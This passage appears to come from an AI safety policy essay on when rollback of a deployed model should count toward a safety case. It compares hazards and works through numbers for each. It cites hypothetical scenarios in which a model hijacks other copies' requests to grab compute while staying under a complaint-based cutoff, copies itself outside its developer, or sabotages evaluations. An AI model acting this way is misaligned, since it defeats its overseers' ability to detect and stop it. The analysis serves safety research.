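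Agents make the category larger because they take actions as well as answer questions. According to Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (2026), an agent's action can be exactly reversed only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person or system responsible for the action already has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They put 115 of the 536 software tools they examined in the least reversible class, but these labels are drafts. When one of the two reviewed 148 of the labels with AI help, he agreed with only 75 and rated most of the other tools less reversible. Asking the agent to clean up may add to the damage. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examined agents that carried on after an action had only partly gone through. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the agent then did something harmful, most often by repeating the action,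 and none of the 30 harms was repaired. After rolling back the model, people therefore still have to check its past actions one by one.

### Harm that comes without a warning

Rollback needs a trigger. When users posted screenshots of GPT-4o's flattery, most of the harm they were reporting was mild and came early, so their posts served as a warning. Some hazards have no visible, mild early stage that could prompt a rollback.

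Hidden flaws in code are the clearest case. Suppose a model writes 1,000 changes a week to its customers' software, and one change in 2,000 contains an exploitable flaw. After 26 weeks there are 13 such flaws. An attacker uses one, investigators trace it to the model, and the developer withdraws the model that afternoon. The other 12 flaws remain in customers' software, and finding them means re-examining 26,000 changes. Withdrawal prevents only the flaws that the model would have written later.

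Review ought to catch some of these flaws earlier, but Carlucci and colleagues describe several ways it could fail inside an AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI had described monitoring that examined an agent's work after a session ended, so a warning could arrive after someone had merged the code. Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside the code, which inclines them to check whether the code does what the agent intended rather than look for what else it does. Over months, tests and documentation written by the agent become the standard for judging its later work. If the agent consistently misses a certain kind of flaw, its tests may miss it too. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that any of this happens in practice.

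Slow influence on people's beliefs is even harder to notice. Suppose a model's habitual phrasing leads one user in 200 to change their mind about a political question over a year. With ten million users, that is 50,000 people. None of them has anything to report, and each conversation looks ordinary. A developer surveying users and a comparison group would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect a shift that small (assuming opinion is evenly split, a 5 per cent false-positive rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift). It would also have to show that the groups did not differ at the start.

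O'Brien and colleagues warn that diffuse social harms may never register as incidents, and they are unsure whether withdrawing or restricting a model would be an effective response. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is more hopeful. It recommends long-term monitoring for harms that build up gradually, since they leave more time to intervene. A developer could keep a random group of users on an older model and regularly survey both them and users of the new one. If that trial could detect a shift in its first months, rollback might earn credit for reducing harm in later months. Without the trial, the extra time is no use because developers wouldn't know when to intervene.

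A better monitor alone doesn't justify credit for rollback. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes monitoring as primarily a way to detect and report problems, not to reduce risk directly. The developer also has to show that the monitor's warning comes before the harm and that someone acts on it.

### Hazards that can disable the response

Drills measure how well staff and equipment perform when nothing is working against them. If a model tried to prevent its own withdrawal, a hundred successful drills would be little evidence that the rollback would work. Anthropic's sketches of hypothetical safety cases acknowledge the same difficulty with testing, since a sufficiently capable model might sabotage the evaluations meant to measure it.

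O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which one copy of a model, asked to develop an antiviral drug, decides it needs more computing power. It hijacks customers' requests to other copies and replaces them with pieces of its own task. The share of answers that make no sense rises from about 15 per cent to 30 per cent over an hour. An automatic rule cuts off most customers when users mark 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory.

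Only about a tenth of the nonsensical answers reach a person who could mark them. When 15 per cent of answers are nonsensical, users can therefore mark at most 1.5 per cent of all answers, and they reach that rule's limit only when 30 per cent are nonsensical. A model that took half as much computing power could have stayed under the limit indefinitely. Even after the rule takes effect, a few approved customers keep their access, and the hijacking continues among them until staff shut the model down completely. The shutdown works because, in the scenario, the model doesn't interfere with it.

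O'Brien and colleagues also describe a scenario they call hypothetical, in which a model copies itself to machines outside the company. The developer would then lose control of the cause as well.

Neglect can also disable a response, even when no model is hostile. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the same company policies determine what agents may do, how strictly people review their work and which alerts sound. Staff under pressure to work faster grant exceptions and delete alert rules that have never caught anything. Each change is reasonable, but they all loosen control, and eventually a problem that one safeguard misses gets past the others too. In the published safety frameworks, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role with authority to expand a deployment temporarily before an audit, but none with authority to shrink one. They add that such a role may exist without being public.

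A developer could earn back some credit by showing that the model cannot interfere with rollback. Separate staff would operate the rollback switch on systems that the model cannot reach and did not help write. An outside team with every permission the model has would also have to try to block a withdrawal and fail. The result would no longer count once the developer released a more capable model or gave the existing one new permissions.

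### Nine hazards compared

| Hazard | Speed of harm | Can anyone undo it? | Who would notice? | Does withdrawal reach the cause? | Credit for rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biological or chemical information already given to a user | Attack may come months later | No | Monitoring staff, or nobody | No | None |
| Autonomous cyberattack lasting hours | Hours | Partly; stolen data stays stolen | The victim, perhaps afterwards | Only while the agent runs on the developer's service | None, unless the developer has demonstrated a faster response |
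| Stolen or published weights | Any | No | Possibly nobody | No | None |
| Hidden flaws in code the model wrote | Months | Yes, once someone finds them | An attacker or a reviewer | No; the code keeps running | None |
| Slow influence on many users' beliefs | Months to years | Rarely | Probably nobody | Only future conversations | None, without a trial able to detect it |
| A model that acts against its overseers | Unknown | Unknown | Staff, unless the model evades them | Perhaps not | None, unless the model cannot interfere |
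| Behavioural regression after an update | Days to weeks | Mostly | Users and staff | Yes, on hosted surfaces | Partial |
| Misconfigured safeguard | Hours to weeks | Not for answers already given | Automatic test requests | Yes, on hosted surfaces | Partial |
| Misuse that needs weeks of continued access | Weeks to months | No, once an attempt succeeds | Monitors and red teams | Yes, unless people switch to another model | Partial |

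The World Internet Conference sorts risks by urgency and by how widespread and reversible the consequences are. For harms that are urgent, widespread and hard to reverse, it emphasizes assessment before release and treats rollback as preparation for intervening afterwards. For local, easily corrected problems, it recommends routine management. The table is consistent with that ordering but adds columns for who would notice the problem and whether withdrawal would address the cause. Those columns matter most for hidden code flaws, which might look like good candidates for rollback because people can repair them.

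The report also predicts that risks will move between its groups as AI becomes more capable and more deeply embedded in other systems. Likewise, misuse that needs 12 weeks of a model's help today may need two days of a later model's help, and the developer would then have to remove the credit for rollback.

### What partial credit requires

A behavioural regression after an update is the most favourable case for rollback, because the previous version is usually still available and people often notice the change. To earn credit, the developer needs detection times from planted regressions, the full list of response times on each surface, a fallback that researchers have tested for the same fault, and a written trigger that specifies a measure and a level. The credit should cover only the kinds of regression that the tests included. Ten planted cases of exaggerated flattery, for example, don't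 show how soon anyone would notice that a model had become worse at warning people about dangerous combinations of medicines.

**A misconfigured safeguard** is easier to detect because software can keep checking it. Every ten minutes, for example, it could send each surface a harmless request that the safeguard is supposed to block.

Suppose a faulty update turns off a filter, 40 dangerous requests arrive each day, and without the checks nobody would notice for 20 days. The model would answer 800 of them. If the checks and a rollback restore the filter in two hours, the model answers about three, and the developer can claim no credit for those because rollback came too late to prevent them. Rollback would prevent the other 797, more than 99 per cent, if it always worked and reached every surface. With the earlier figures of 0.9 for reliability and 0.8 for coverage, the credit falls to about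 72 per cent. The developer also has to show that the checks resemble real misuse, since a damaged filter might still block the standard test request while letting reworded ones through.

Rollback can earn credit against **misuse that needs weeks of continued access** because it interrupts people before they finish. Suppose an attempt takes 12 weeks of help from the model, people start attempts at a steady rate once a jailbreak appears, and the jailbreak would work for 24 weeks without rollback. Even then, only attempts that begin in the first 12 weeks could finish. The comparison below shows how much difference that delay makes, assuming that people who lose access give up.

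| Time from jailbreak to withdrawal | Harm averted if an attempt takes 12 weeks | Harm averted if one answer is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 100% | 79% |
| 12 weeks | 100% | 50% |
| 15 weeks | 75% | 38% |

Clymer and colleagues rely on this kind of delay in their safety case, which defines an attempt as taking more than two weeks. A real developer would need evidence for the 12 weeks, such as measurements of how far novices get with an unfiltered model in a safe substitute task. It would also need to time detection using planted accounts that misuse the model patiently. Finally, it would need a reason to think that people who lose access can't finish alone or with a competitor's model. If half of them could finish anyway, the credit would halve.

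### Requiring rollback without crediting it

A developer that earns no credit for rollback might not build it. O'Brien and colleagues don't discuss credit, but they give good reason for this concern. Pulling a model can damage a company's reputation, cost it revenue and expose it to legal claims, while a less careful competitor gains its customers. O'Brien and colleagues warn that these pressures may lead companies to underinvest in the necessary systems or set too high a threshold for using them.

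Rollback should be required whether or not it lowers the risk estimate. Chemical plants train their operators even though training earns no credit as a separate safeguard in layer-of-protection analysis. A safety case could likewise be valid only while the developer holds a tested fallback model and has completed a full drill in the past six months. If the developer missed a drill, the case would lapse, and so would permission to deploy. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that policymakers explore ways to encourage or mandate such preparations. They also mention financial incentives, liability for companies that fail to pull a dangerous model promptly, and a mutual insurance fund, like those shipowners use, that could cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model.

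Crediting rollback too freely also creates bad incentives. O'Brien and colleagues warn that competition may lead developers to play down risks before release and then rely too much on corrections afterwards. If the developer from the first example, whose model carries a risk four times the limit, could claim that rollback prevents most attacks with biological weapons, it could release the model without improving its filters. Without that credit, it has to improve the filters or remove the capability, and it still has to build the switch.

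If rollback is required but earns no credit, a developer that can withdraw a model in ten minutes gains nothing over one that barely meets a ten-hour standard. Giving rollback partial credit against regressions, misconfigured safeguards and slow misuse makes up for some of this, because developers use the same mechanism for those hazards and earn more credit if it is faster.

### Stopping further cases

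O'Brien and colleagues argue that when containment of one incident fails, further restrictions may still prevent others like it. A pathogen design that is already circulating cannot be recalled, but restricting the model to a few approved users may stop the next person from obtaining such a design. On this view, rollback can limit the extent of harm even when the harm is irreversible.

How much credit rollback deserves depends on how common the harm is and whether staff learn of the problem before or after the first disaster. Suppose there are five attempts a year to cause a catastrophe with a model's help, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and the developer withdraws the model as soon as one succeeds. Without withdrawal, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.05 a year. Withdrawal prevents only a second or later catastrophe in the same year, which lowers the expected number by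 about 2 per cent. If each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, withdrawal would lower the expected number by 61 per cent.

Stopping repeats achieves very little for rare catastrophes. It achieves nothing if the safety case limits the probability that any catastrophe happens, as in the sketch with a threshold of one in ten million a year, because the first catastrophe has already broken the limit.

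Rollback could earn some credit if attacks inspire imitators. If a successful attack inspired four more by people who also needed the model, withdrawing the model after the first could avert roughly four fifths of the harm. The developer would have to show that the imitators would need the model and could not just use the method the first attacker had published.

The safety case can treat the first success and later ones as separate hazards. Rollback earns no credit against the first success or against information already given out. It can earn partial credit against later successes if the developer has evidence that staff would discover the first one and act before the next.

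### Useful models that a strict rule might block

Clymer and colleagues caution that overly conservative evaluations can raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes developers as balancing risk reduction against keeping a model's beneficial capabilities. A rule that rounds small credits for rollback down to zero will sometimes block a model that was safe enough and would have helped people.

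The more credit the rule removes, the more often it fails a model that should pass. Suppose rollback would avert 10 per cent of the harm from some hazard and the rule counts it as nothing. The rule then changes the decision only for models whose risk before rollback is between 1 and 1.11 times the limit. Experts in the nuclear industry's study of portable pumps disagreed by up to a factor of ten about how often staff would make a mistake, so an 11 per cent margin is much smaller than the uncertainty in most risk estimates.

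The no-credit rule blocks more acceptable models when a developer has a fast automatic response to cyberattacks but too few tests to prove it works. Rollback might avert 80 per cent of the harm, in which case a model with up to five times the permitted risk before rollback would be acceptable. The developer can fix this by running more tests. Until it does, a reviewer can't distinguish it from a developer whose automatic response doesn't work.

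Developers can also change a deployment so that rollback becomes useful. An agent that makes payments could hold each one for 24 hours before sending it. Harm would then take a day instead of seconds, and a developer with a demonstrated response time of 16 hours could cancel many of the bad payments and begin to claim credit for doing so. The delay would make the agent slower, which some customers may not want.
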